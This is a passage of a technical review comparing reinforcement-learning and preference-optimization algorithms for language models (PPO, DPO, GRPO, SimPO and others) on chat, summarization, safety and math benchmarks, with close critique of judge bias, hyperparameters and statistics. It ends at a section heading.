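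Longer answers could also inflate the chat gains. Athene-RM-8B tends to score longer answers higher, and responses grew during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit this effect. The online lead is just as clear in AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates, so length alone is unlikely to explain it.

Choosing the wrong reward hurt performance more than choosing the wrong algorithm. Training only on chat with online DPO lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, a larger change than any gap between algorithms on that test. Training only on math raised the AlpacaEval score slightly, from 32.0 to 36.2 with GPT-4o as judge. A run that mixed both rewards reached 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, close to or above the runs trained on a single reward. An algorithm can therefore work well on both tasks even when training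 on one does little for the other.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness data

WildChat prompts are mostly ordinary requests, and the case for online training is weaker on safety data. Ivison and colleagues found almost no overall difference between PPO and DPO when training on HH-RLHF (57.9 and 57.8). DPO scored slightly higher on safety (93.4 to 92.8) and truthfulness (60.0 to 58.0). Xu and colleagues found that PPO did better on the same dataset, but they scored replies to HH-RLHF prompts, while Ivison and colleagues used general benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues' supervised model already scored 91.8 on safety, which left little room for any algorithm to improve on it.

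On SafeRLHF, the results differ for helpfulness and harmlessness. PPO was far more helpful than iterative DPO with both Llama 1 and Llama 2 as the base. With Llama 1, iterative DPO gave safe responses 100% of the time, compared with 98.6% for PPO, and had the better harmlessness score. With Llama 2, the safety rates were nearly equal and PPO had the better harmlessness score. A model can become safer by refusing more or saying less, so a comparison that reports only harmlessness may miss most of the difference between two algorithms. Offline DPO on Llama 2 had the same trade-off. Filtering out pairs in which both responses were safe raised its safety rate from 80.8% to 95.8% but lowered its helpfulness from +2.46, which was above PPO's +1.69, to −2.86.

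The most direct report of a reversal for GRPO comes from the first version of Yu (2026), a paper now titled *Ordinal Credit Assignment*. That version introduced Hard-Pair-GRPO and tested it on HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Standard GRPO scored 78.2 on helpfulness and 81.5 on harmlessness, while DPO scored 80.1 and 82.8. If the result held up, GRPO would lose to offline DPO on human preferences, even though it beat offline DPO on math in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues.

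There are good reasons to give this result little weight. The gaps are 1.9 and 1.3 points, reported without error bars or the number of runs, and the reference list gives the wrong title for the paper that introduced GRPO. The November 2026 version replaces the language-model training with small networks on simulated control tasks. The first version had reported that its comparison-based methods beat PPO on one of these tasks, a running robot called HalfCheetah. In the new version, which uses a different comparison-based method and ten random seeds, PPO scores about twice as high as the best variant that learns from comparisons alone.

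## Google's benchmark of RLHF algorithms on summaries and dialogue

The more algorithm rankings differ between preference tasks, the less well a math ranking can predict them all. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Google Research, measures how much these rankings differ, using more than 3,500 training runs on summarization and dialogue. None of the runs involved math or code, so the benchmark doesn't directly test transfer from those domains.

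Every run started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters that already had supervised training for its task. The summary prompts came from TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had paid people to compare summaries of these posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The dialogue prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A 2B reward model supplied the reward on both tasks. Additional summary runs instead used a fixed rule that combined a length penalty with ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference summary.

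Each algorithm had the same compute budget. Spangher and colleagues tried three learning rates, three weights for the KL penalty and three values of one algorithm-specific setting. They used reward and ROUGE to pick the best runs. They then compared the resulting model with its starting model on 200 prompts, using a 7B Gemma model as the judge.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of algorithms tested. The abstract gives seventeen, the introduction lists sixteen, and the table of win rates has eighteen. The introduction's count may be left over from an earlier workshop version, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, which also gave sixteen. DPO here is the online version, which collects new preferences during training, so the results are not evidence about offline DPO. "REINFORCE" means the version without a baseline, and the benchmark does not include RLOO.

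### Which algorithms moved

The table shows the ten algorithms with the highest win rates on summaries, according to the 7B judge. The last two columns give win rates from a 2B reward model.

| Algorithm | How it learns | Summaries, 7B | Dialogue, 7B | Summaries, 2B | Dialogue, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Compares samples within a group | 75% | 68% | 65% | 63% |
| DPO | Fresh pairs of responses | 69% | 69% | 62% | 67% |
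| REINFORCE with baseline | Reward minus expected reward | 69% | 69% | 66% | 64% |
| IPO | Pairs, with a fixed target for the gap | 69% | 51% | 66% | 48% |
| Best-of-N cloning | Imitates the best of N samples | 68% | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| REINFORCE | Raw reward | 64% | 67% | 60% | 62% |
| GPO | A family that includes DPO and IPO | 64% | 49% | 61% | 46% |
| RSO | Discards weaker samples | 61% | 66% | 58% | 61% |
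| DRO | Single scored responses | 61% | 58% | 58% | 52% |
| PPO | Clipped updates with a value model | 58% | 59% | 54% | 57% |

The other eight scored between 35% and 57% on summaries. Across all eighteen algorithms, the rank correlation between summaries and dialogue is 0.71 with the 7B judge and 0.65 with the 2B one, far higher than chance would produce. Sampling noise also lowers the measured correlation. With 200 prompts per win rate, it would be a little under 0.9 even if the true rankings on the two tasks were identical.

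IPO and GPO cause most of the disagreement between the two tasks. IPO fell from 69% on summaries to 51% on dialogue, which took it from a tie for second place to thirteenth. GPO fell from 64% to 49%. The correlation among the other sixteen algorithms is 0.90. GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with baseline stayed near the top, with at least 68% on both tasks.

The high correlation across all eighteen algorithms is of limited use for choosing one, because it partly reflects agreement about which algorithms are bad. Deep Q-networks, a method known for learning Atari games, came last on both tasks, which raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose an algorithm for a chat model. Among the ten algorithms in the table, the correlation is only about 0.4, which is too low to distinguish from zero with so few algorithms. Selecting the leaders on one task lowers the correlation somewhat by itself.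 Even so, a team choosing at random from the four leaders on summaries could have picked IPO, which barely beat its starting model on dialogue.

These figures also limit how well math results could predict both rankings. If two rankings have a correlation of 0.71, no third ranking can have a correlation above 0.92 with both. Math is unlikely to get near that limit, because the summary and dialogue runs shared a model family, a tuning procedure and a judge, and a math benchmark would usually share none of these with a chat evaluation. A correlation of 0.7 between math and chat would already be a good result.

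The drops are too large to be sampling noise. IPO's 18-point drop has a standard error of 4.8, and GPO's 15-point drop has a standard error of 4.9. Reversals between two particular algorithms are much harder to find. IPO led PPO by 11 points on summaries (standard error 4.8) and trailed it by 8 on dialogue (standard error 5.0), so only the first gap is clear. If the errors in the win rates are independent, none of the 153 possible pairs has one algorithm clearly ahead on summaries and the other clearly ahead on dialogue. Comparing the verdicts prompt by prompt might reveal some clear reversals. With 200 prompts, two algorithms measured against the same starting model need to be about 14 points apart for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

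Online DPO beat PPO by 11 points on summaries and 10 on dialogue, whereas PPO generally beat offline DPO in the 2024 comparisons. DPO and GRPO were within sampling error of each other on both tasks, much as Lanchantin and colleagues found on math.

A smaller study, *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026), ranked four methods in the same order on both datasets. It trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 as the judge. Its own method came first, followed by DPO, best-of-N and PPO. Four methods would rank in the same order by chance one time in 24. The study did not include IPO or GPO, whose ranks changed most between the datasets in Google's benchmark.

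### A judge that is right 70% of the time

Spangher and colleagues report that their judge is 70% accurate, but they don't say which comparisons they used to measure this. That figure is hard to reconcile with their win rates.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for what an imperfect judge reports on average. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it applies to win rates too. Let θ be the share of prompts on which people would prefer the trained model. Let a be the probability that the judge picks the trained model when people would, and b the probability that it picks the starting model when people would. Then

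reported win rate = (a + b − 1)θ + (1 − b).

If the judge's errors are random, a and b are both 0.7, and the formula becomes 0.4θ + 0.3, which gives reported rates between 30% and 70%. GRPO scored 75% on summaries. Luck in the choice of 200 prompts could turn 70% into 75%, since the gap is only 1.5 standard errors, but a rate of 70% would require people to prefer GRPO's summary on every prompt. The three algorithms at 69% would need a true win rate of 97.5%, which is almost as hard to believe.

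A judge that leans toward trained models shifts the range of possible win rates without widening it. For example, if a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, which still average 0.7, the range moves up to 40–80%. On summaries, the reported win rates ranged from 35% for deep Q-networks to 75% for GRPO, also a span of 40 points. Apart from sampling noise, a judge with 70% average accuracy and the same error rates for every algorithm could produce both numbers only if people always preferred GRPO's summaries to the starting model's and never preferred those of deep Q-networks. So either the judge was more accurate than 70% on these comparisons, or its errors depended on the algorithm.

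The judge may well have been more accurate. Test sets of human preferences contain many close calls, on which people disagree. In the original TL;DR work, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on TL;DR and on Anthropic's helpfulness data and got accuracies between 66% and 80%. A judge that scores 70% on such pairs should do better when one of two summaries is obviously bad, as summaries from a failed training run often are.

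The ranking is less secure if the errors instead depended on the algorithm, and the benchmark contains a hint that they did. The 7B judge gave a higher win rate than the 2B model in 35 of 36 cases, by about 4 points on average, and the same rate in the other. If the errors were random, a more accurate judge would move win rates further from 50%, raising those above it and lowering those below. But the 7B judge raised 12 of the 13 win rates that the 2B model put below 50%. The two therefore differ in how much they favor trained models in general.

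Both judges are also Gemma models, like the policies and the training reward model, and related models tend to make the same mistakes. On summaries from a trained policy, Stiennon and colleagues found that their two reward models agreed with each other 71% of the time but with human labelers only 57% and 62%. Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models that shared a pretraining run with ones that didn't, and found that when one model picked the best of several responses, the ones from its pretraining run overrated the pick.

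Later studies found the same among general language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favor models trained on the output of a model related to the judge. The bias was 8.9% when the judge and the model that generated the data belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they did not.

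If the judge's bias is the same for every algorithm, it changes the win rates but not their order. The order can change if some algorithms exploit errors that the reward model and the judge share, which makes those algorithms look better than they are. GRPO's first place on summaries is doubtful for this reason. With the 2B model, REINFORCE with baseline led GRPO 66% to 65%. When the 7B judge replaced the 2B model, GRPO gained 10 points and REINFORCE with baseline gained 3. GRPO's larger gain could also mean that the 7B judge recognizes better summaries that the 2B model misses. Human labels on some of the same pairs would help to decide between these explanations. Lee and colleagues use such labels to estimate a and b and correct the win rate, but the correction magnifies the noise. At 70% accuracy, a standard error of 3.3 points grows to about 8, even if a and b are known exactly.

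The finding that IPO collapses on dialogue is more reliable than the finding that GRPO ranks first, because both judges put the collapse at 18 points. The two judges could still be wrong in the same way.

### Rewards that are exact but wrong

The rule-based runs come closest to the comparison between math and chat. They used the same model, posts and algorithms and changed only the reward, from a neural network's estimate to a ROUGE score that a program computes. ROUGE always gives the same summary the same score and has none of the learned errors of a reward model.

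An exact reward can still measure the wrong thing. The version of ROUGE used here measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in the same order, with the reference, so a good summary in different words scores badly. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, and about 50% of the time, which is chance, on summaries from a model trained on human feedback. When they sampled many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by a reward model. A math checker is also exact, but an answer that passes it is nearly always correct, so results with ROUGE can't substitute for results on math.

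Such rewards can work when the references are good enough. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models for general chat with BLEU as the reward. BLEU is an older machine translation metric that scores a text's overlap with references. Across four chat benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.3 before training, 44.6 after training with BLEU and 45.9 with a strong reward model. Random rewards raised its average only to 35.3. With Llama-3.1-8B, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, 32.2 to 31.6.

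Reference quality may explain much of the difference from ROUGE on TL;DR. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU agreed with human preferences more than 72% of the time, but with one from a 0.5B model it agreed only 60.9% of the time, less often than choosing the longer answer did. The TL;DR references are summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, and labelers preferred the output of a 1.3B model trained on human feedback to these references 61% of the time. Chang and colleagues used only GRPO for reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether algorithms would rank the same with BLEU as with a reward model.

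The Google benchmark also ran many algorithms with its rule-based reward, but it reports those results as curves of reward and ROUGE, without win rates. The curves can show which algorithms raise the score most, but not whether anyone would prefer the summaries. Spangher and colleagues describe "rough agreement" between the order by ROUGE and the order by win rate, and name GRPO, DPO, IPO, REINFORCE with baseline and best-of-N cloning as the leaders. These are also the top five on summaries with the 7B judge. Some agreement is expected, because ROUGE helped to select the runs that the judge evaluated. This limited evidence suggests that changing the task from summaries to dialogue hurt IPO more than changing the reward on summaries did.

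### The best settings in each case

If exact and learned rewards required different training, the best settings might differ between them in a consistent way. The table lists the best learning rate and KL weight for the algorithms discussed most here.

| Algorithm | Summaries, rule | Summaries, reward model | Dialogue, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | 10⁻⁷, 0.05 | 10⁻⁷, 0.05 | 10⁻⁷, 0.05 |
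| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁷, 0.05 | 10⁻⁷, 0.10 | 10⁻⁷, 0.05 |
| GRPO | 10⁻⁷, 0.10 | 10⁻⁷, 0.30 | 10⁻⁷, 0.10 |
| DPO | 10⁻⁷, 0.05 | 10⁻⁷, 0.30 | 10⁻⁷, 0.30 |
| PPO | 10⁻⁷, 0.05 | 10⁻⁶, 0.10 | 10⁻⁷, 0.10 |
| IPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 0.05 | 10⁻⁷, 0.10 | 10⁻⁶, 0.10 |
| GPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 0.30 | 10⁻⁷, 0.10 | 10⁻⁷, 0.10 |

On summaries, REINFORCE, GRPO, DPO, PPO and IPO all did best with a weaker KL penalty under the rule than under the reward model. This fits the usual practice of relaxing the penalty when a program computes the reward. But GPO and three algorithms not shown did the opposite. REINFORCE and GRPO also had the same best settings for dialogue, which used a learned reward, as for summaries with the rule. These differences could easily be chance, since there were only three values to choose from and the results were noisy.

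IPO's settings may help explain its fall. Its chosen run on dialogue had ten times the learning rate of its run on summaries with a reward model, and IPO's own regularization weight was 0 instead of 0.5. Both changes let the policy move further from its starting point. Runs were selected partly by reward, so the chosen run could have been one that had learned to exploit the reward model. But GPO fell almost as far with an unchanged learning rate and a higher regularization weight, so this can't be the whole explanation.

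The sweep may also have missed better settings. The lowest learning rate it tried, 10⁻⁷, was best for most algorithms, which suggests that some would have done better with an even lower one. (The list of best settings also includes 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is not one of the three rates described in the text.) For PPO, the sweep varied the sampling temperature but not the batch size or advantage normalization, which had made a large difference to PPO in Xu and colleagues' experiments on code. PPO ranked below REINFORCE, which agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' earlier case against PPO, but a better-tuned PPO might have ranked higher.

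### High rewards for broken text

Spangher and colleagues report that mode collapse, in which a policy gives nearly the same output whatever the prompt, sometimes produced artificially high rewards. Their examples of bad output include a summary that repeats the fragment "increa" dozens of times, another that consists of the single letter "A", and a third that follows its post fairly well but contains the phrase "Great hangout nonetheless nonetheless". They don't say which algorithms or rewards produced these examples, so the examples aren't evidence against any particular method.

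Even the examples of good output are oddly written. They drop the spaces between sentences, leave out subjects and put words in capitals, as in "He simply STOPS talking/seeing after a planned date initially." The clipped style may come from Reddit, or from training that pushes the model to fit as much of the post as possible into a short summary.

Spangher and colleagues recommend reading reward curves alside win rates, because a collapsed policy can have a high reward and a poor win rate. This check detects collapse only if the judge gives the broken text a low rating. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long, unresponsive reply that all five reward models in a group scored well. A judge from the same model family as the reward model could make the same kind of mistake, and then both the reward and the win rate would be high.

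## OXRL: rankings across mathematics tests and model sizes

Google's benchmark used models with 2 billion parameters, while Lanchantin and colleagues compared algorithms on math and chat at 8 billion. If the best algorithm depends on model size, two such studies could disagree for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested whether model size changes which algorithm works best for math. Li built OXRL, a framework in which 51 algorithms share the same data handling and evaluation code. The study included about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

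Every run trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitated the dataset's solutions. The offline preference methods learned from pairs of the model's own solutions. The online methods sampled four new solutions per problem and had no KL penalty. The main online method, SGRPO, is a version of GRPO that the developers deliberately changed for stability, according to the oxRL website, so its results may not hold for standard GRPO.

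The table shows the percentage of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that each model solved.

| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO, which learns from unpaired responses | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
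| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

Among the five offline methods, SimPO rose from last at 1.5B to first at 7B, while SFT fell from first to last. The correlation between the rankings at the two sizes is −0.9, just short of statistical significance for five methods.

Li ran no online algorithms at 3B or 7B, where each run would have needed two GPUs, so this reversal involves only offline algorithms. At 1.5B, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points. But two other GRPO variants, GSPO and CISPO, reached only 39.6% and 5.2%, so the choice of variant mattered more than the choice between SGRPO and DPO.

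### SimPO's loss and its settings

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, simplified DPO by removing the frozen copy of the policy. Their loss for a pair of responses is

−log σ((β/|y₊|) log π(y₊ | x) − (β/|y₋|) log π(y₋ | x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in response y. The score of a response is its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. Meng and colleagues chose this average because it is close to what guides the model when it writes. Because DPO scores improvement over the frozen copy instead, a policy trained with it still gave the rejected response the higher average probability in almost half of the pairs that DPO's own score ranked correctly.

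Dividing by length keeps long responses from dominating the updates. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model wrote long, repetitive text. The margin γ requires the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a minimum amount.

Li's settings for SimPO were very different from the original ones. Meng and colleagues used a β of 2.0 or 2.5 and a γ between 0.3 and 1.6 in their four main experiments, while Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. The margin is met when the average log-probability per token of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by γ/β, which was between 0.12 and 0.8 in the original experiments but 5 in Li's. With a gap of 5, the preferred response's tokens must be, on a geometric average, about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's.

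No realistic amount of training would reach that target, so the loss keeps driving large updates. Each pair's weight in the update is σ(γ − βΔ), where Δ is the current gap in average log-probability. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4, one of the original settings, the weight falls from 0.80 at Δ = 0 to 0.25 at Δ = 1. With Li's settings, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 over the same range, so training pushes almost as hard on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Meng and colleagues found that too large a margin can make a model degenerate, and SimPO has no KL penalty to limit the damage.

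SimPO's last place at 1.5B may therefore result from its settings. Li says the study used the published defaults for its DPO variants, but this is not true of SimPO.

### Answer formatting at 7B

SimPO came first at 7B with the same β and γ, so bad settings can't explain that result. Li's explanation is that a 7B model already solves most GSM8K problems, so the differences between methods come from whether the model presents its answer in the expected form.

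Li scored each response by strict matching, which accepts only a number that follows the marker "####", and by flexible matching, which takes the last number in the response. The documentation of XTuner, another training library, defines both rules the same way. The main results use strict matching. The 1.5B scores below come from Li's original runs, and the averages in the first table come from later reruns.

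| Algorithm | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible matching at 7B, SimPO drops from first to fourth and DPO takes the lead. The SimPO model seems to have kept writing after finishing its answers, which strict matching does not penalize, although Li describes those answers as exceptionally well formatted. A response can pass the strict rule and fail the flexible one only if the model gives the right answer after the marker and then writes another number, and the SimPO model must have done this on at least 64 problems.

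With flexible matching, the rank correlation between the 1.5B and 7B results weakens from −0.9 to −0.3. Even under strict matching, SimPO leads DPO at 7B by only 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.4.

The reversal between SFT and DPO is more convincing. Under flexible matching, SFT leads DPO by 5.8 points at 1.5B (standard error 1.9) and trails it by 4.7 points at 7B (standard error 1.5). Strict matching gives the same winner at each size. This is evidence that a ranking on one verifiable task can change with model size, but the clearest case involves SFT, which imitates solutions without using a reward.

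Formatting distorts the 3B results even more. The untrained 3B model scored 62.9% under flexible matching but 10.7% under strict matching. In the first table, SFT appears to improve this model by 7.7 points, but under flexible matching the original SFT run scored 44.3%, almost 19 points below the untrained model. DPO and SimPO scored slightly lower than SFT. All three also scored below their 1.5B counterparts, which suggests that something other than model size lowered the 3B scores.

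### Model size or training method

The training method also changed with model size. Li updated all the weights of the smaller models but trained the 7B model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

To separate the effects of model size and LoRA, Li trained the 3B model with full training and with LoRA. SFT scored 18.4% with full training and 18.0% with LoRA, DPO scored 14.4% and 16.0%, and SimPO scored 6.9% both times. Li concluded that size caused the reversal. But LoRA might still matter at 7B, where Li had no full training run to compare, and the 3B scores mostly measure formatting. SimPO also solved exactly 91 problems with each method, and SFT solved exactly 238 both with LoRA and in its original full training run. These ties are surprising because the two methods train different weights, so the comparison needs repeating.

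A software bug limits the results further. Li gave each run a random seed, but the code never passed it to the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data. Runs with different seeds therefore trained on the same problems in the same order and usually produced identical models. Li found and disclosed the bug, then retrained all five offline methods at 1.5B with three working seeds each. The methods' ranking stayed the same, although SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%.

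Li did not rerun the 7B models, so each 7B score comes from a single run. At 1.5B, SimPO's scores ranged from 36.9% to 41.1% across three seeds. If scores vary even half as much between seeds at 7B, SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO could be due to chance.

### From GSM8K to MATH

Li also tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, and reported that the ranking changed again. SGRPO fell from first to fourth and SimPO rose from last to second.

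| Algorithm | GSM8K | Rank | MATH | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.00 | 1 | 26.58 | 4 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 2 | 27.04 | 1 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 3 | 26.64 | 3 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 4 | 26.50 | 5 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 5 | 26.72 | 2 |

The squared differences in rank are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 20/(5 × 24) = 0. This correlation means little because the five MATH scores are too close to rank reliably. They span only 0.54 points, while a score of 26.7% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of 0.63 points. Five equally good models, each tested on its own random set of 5,000 problems, would typically differ by about 1.5 points from best to worst.

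Because all five models answered the same problems, a paired comparison would be more sensitive. The best model solved 27 more problems than the worst. That difference would be significant at the 5% level only if one model was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 190 of the 5,000 problems. Even that threshold is lenient, because it treats the largest of the ten gaps between pairs of models as if Li had picked that pair in advance.

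The result is therefore good evidence that the differences between the algorithms are very small on MATH, but very weak evidence that their order changes. The 1.5B results don't fit Li's suggestion that algorithm choice matters mostly on tasks that are sensitive to formatting. For the offline methods, strict and flexible scores differ by at most 1.4 points, far too little to explain a 19-point spread on GSM8K.

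A simpler explanation is that brief training on easy problems did little to improve performance on harder ones. Li's listed batch settings imply only about 150 updates per offline run, assuming one example per micro-batch. Averaged over three tests of general reasoning and common sense, every trained 1.5B model scored within 0.3 points of the starting model. Testing whether the algorithms rank differently on MATH would require training models on problems of that kind.

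### Twenty versions of DPO

In a separate experiment, Li trained plain DPO and 19 variants at 1.5B parameters, with five runs each, and concluded that none of the variants beat DPO. If true, this would make much of the search for better preference losses pointless. Li estimates that the loss function changes scores by about 1 point and model size by about 50.

The best variant, ORPO, adds a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response. It averaged 53.9%, against 49.8% for DPO. The p-value was 0.013, above the threshold of 0.0026 that Li set to correct for 19 comparisons. Without that correction, the 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead is about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Only SimPO, at 38.2%, differed significantly from DPO.

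Li says the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, which doesn't fit the reported spread. DPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation and five runs per variant, a true difference would have to be about 4.6 points to have an 80% chance of being detected in a single comparison, and nearly 8 points under Li's stricter threshold. The experiment could easily have missed a variant that was 4 points better.

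The spread itself is doubtful. Li reports that 12 of the 20 versions ended with exactly the same training loss on all five seeds, which points to the shuffling bug. Identical training should produce identical models, and those models should get identical scores because Li's evaluation always picked the most likely next token. Yet every version's accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points.

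Testing each variant with only one setting is another weakness. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) changed only the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size for SFT on math, and the average score rose from 48.3 to 53.8. That gain is larger than ORPO's lead over DPO. They also found two bugs in popular training software that had lowered SFT scores in several published studies. After they fixed the bugs, SFT followed by GRPO beat the newer methods that had reportedly outperformed it. The more damaging bug doesn't affect the DeepSpeed configuration that Li used, but it shows that errors in shared code can produce the same wrong ranking in every study that uses it.

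### Other comparisons on math

No independent group appears to have repeated Li's comparison across model sizes. In the nearest study, *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with six offline losses on solutions from a stronger model. DPO scored 93.5% on GSM8K, while SFT and the other four methods scored 87–88%. DPO also led by 5 to 7 points with Llama-3.2-3B. These results match Li's order at 7B but contradict the order at 3B, where Li found SFT ahead.

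Much of DPO's lead with Qwen3-4B came from SFT making the model worse. The starting model already scored 94.0%, and DPO left that score roughly unchanged. DPO also used one-tenth the learning rate and about one-fortieth as many training examples. These results suggest another explanation for Li's reversal between SFT and DPO, namely that imitating someone else's solutions may help a weak model but do little for a strong one, whatever its size. Li's starting model solved 31% of the problems at 1.5B and 76% at 7B.

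The online result also looks different with a strong starting model. In a second set of runs, Nikolich and colleagues' online GRPO scored 93.7% and DPO 94.2%, whereas SGRPO led DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5B.

### SimPO on chat

Li's experiments used no human preference data, learned reward or chat evaluation, and Li acknowledges that human preferences may produce different rankings. The oxRL code could support a test of this, since it already has an option to take rewards from a trained reward model.

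Meng and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence for offline methods. They trained four models on chat preferences with nine methods, including SimPO and DPO, tuned each method separately, and tested the resulting models on chat and GSM8K. The last column below gives the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and GSM8K across the nine methods.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, SimPO | GSM8K, start | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, SimPO | Correlation |
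|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | −0.25 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | −0.47 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | −0.75 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | −0.85 |

(The paper gives two sets of AlpacaEval scores for some Llama-3-Base models. The other set gives a correlation of −0.73.)

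In all four cases, SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate but lowered the GSM8K score. The correlations are all negative, so methods that did better on chat tended to do worse on math. With nine methods, both Llama correlations are significant at the 5% level.

Since these models trained only on chat data, their GSM8K scores mostly show how much math ability each method destroyed. Methods with an imitation term usually preserved more of it. When Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO, training Llama-3-Instruct on pairs labeled by a better reward model, GSM8K rose from 55.7% to 64.1% and the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. Both changes are far larger than the tests' sampling error, so the term clearly helped on math and hurt on chat. These results don't show whether it would also help a model trained on math, though ORPO, which has a similar term, ranked first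 among Li's 20 versions of DPO.

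## Training with and without a value model

PPO trains a value model to predict how much reward a response will earn. RLOO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ use averages of sampled rewards instead. In 2024, experiments on human preference data suggested that PPO's value model did more harm than good. In 2025, researchers training models to write long math solutions fixed problems with the value model and reported that PPO then beat GRPO. The difference between preference and math tasks could explain why the value model hurt in one case and helped in the other, but so could differences in response length, tuning and base model.

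### Why a baseline lowers variance without adding bias

In REINFORCE's update, (R − b) ∇ log π(y | x), the baseline b contributes −b · E(∇ log π) on average, and that expectation is zero:

E(∇ log π(y | x)) = Σ π(y | x) · ∇π(y | x)/π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Any b that does not depend on y therefore leaves the average update unchanged, even if it is a bad guess at the reward.

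Subtracting a baseline b from the reward changes the variance of the update. For example, suppose a policy with a single weight θ writes response A with probability σ(θ) and response B otherwise. At θ = 0, ∇ log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A earns a reward of 11 and B earns 10, the update without a baseline is +5.5 for A and −5.0 for B. These updates have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 5.25, so it takes 441 responses to reduce the standard error to the size of the average. With b = 10.5, both updates are exactly 0.25, so a single response gives the average.

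For a weight with gradient g, the baseline that minimizes the variance is E(Rg²)/E(g²), an average of the rewards R weighted by g². Most algorithms use a plain average, and the choice of responses to average affects the variance. Suppose the policy solves half of its math prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The table shows the mean squared advantage in this case under different baselines.

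| Baseline | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Average over all prompts | 0.25 |
| One other response to the same prompt (RLOO, k = 2) | 0.18 |
| Three other responses (RLOO, k = 4) | 0.12 |
| The prompt's true success rate | 0.09 |

At the start of a response, a perfect value model would reach the last row, only a quarter below RLOO with four samples. It can help much more later in the response. If a 1,000-token solution contains a fatal algebra mistake at token 300, a good value model's prediction drops to nearly zero there, so the 700 tokens that follow get an advantage near zero. RLOO and GRPO give those tokens the same negative advantage as the mistake.

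### How λ trades variance for bias

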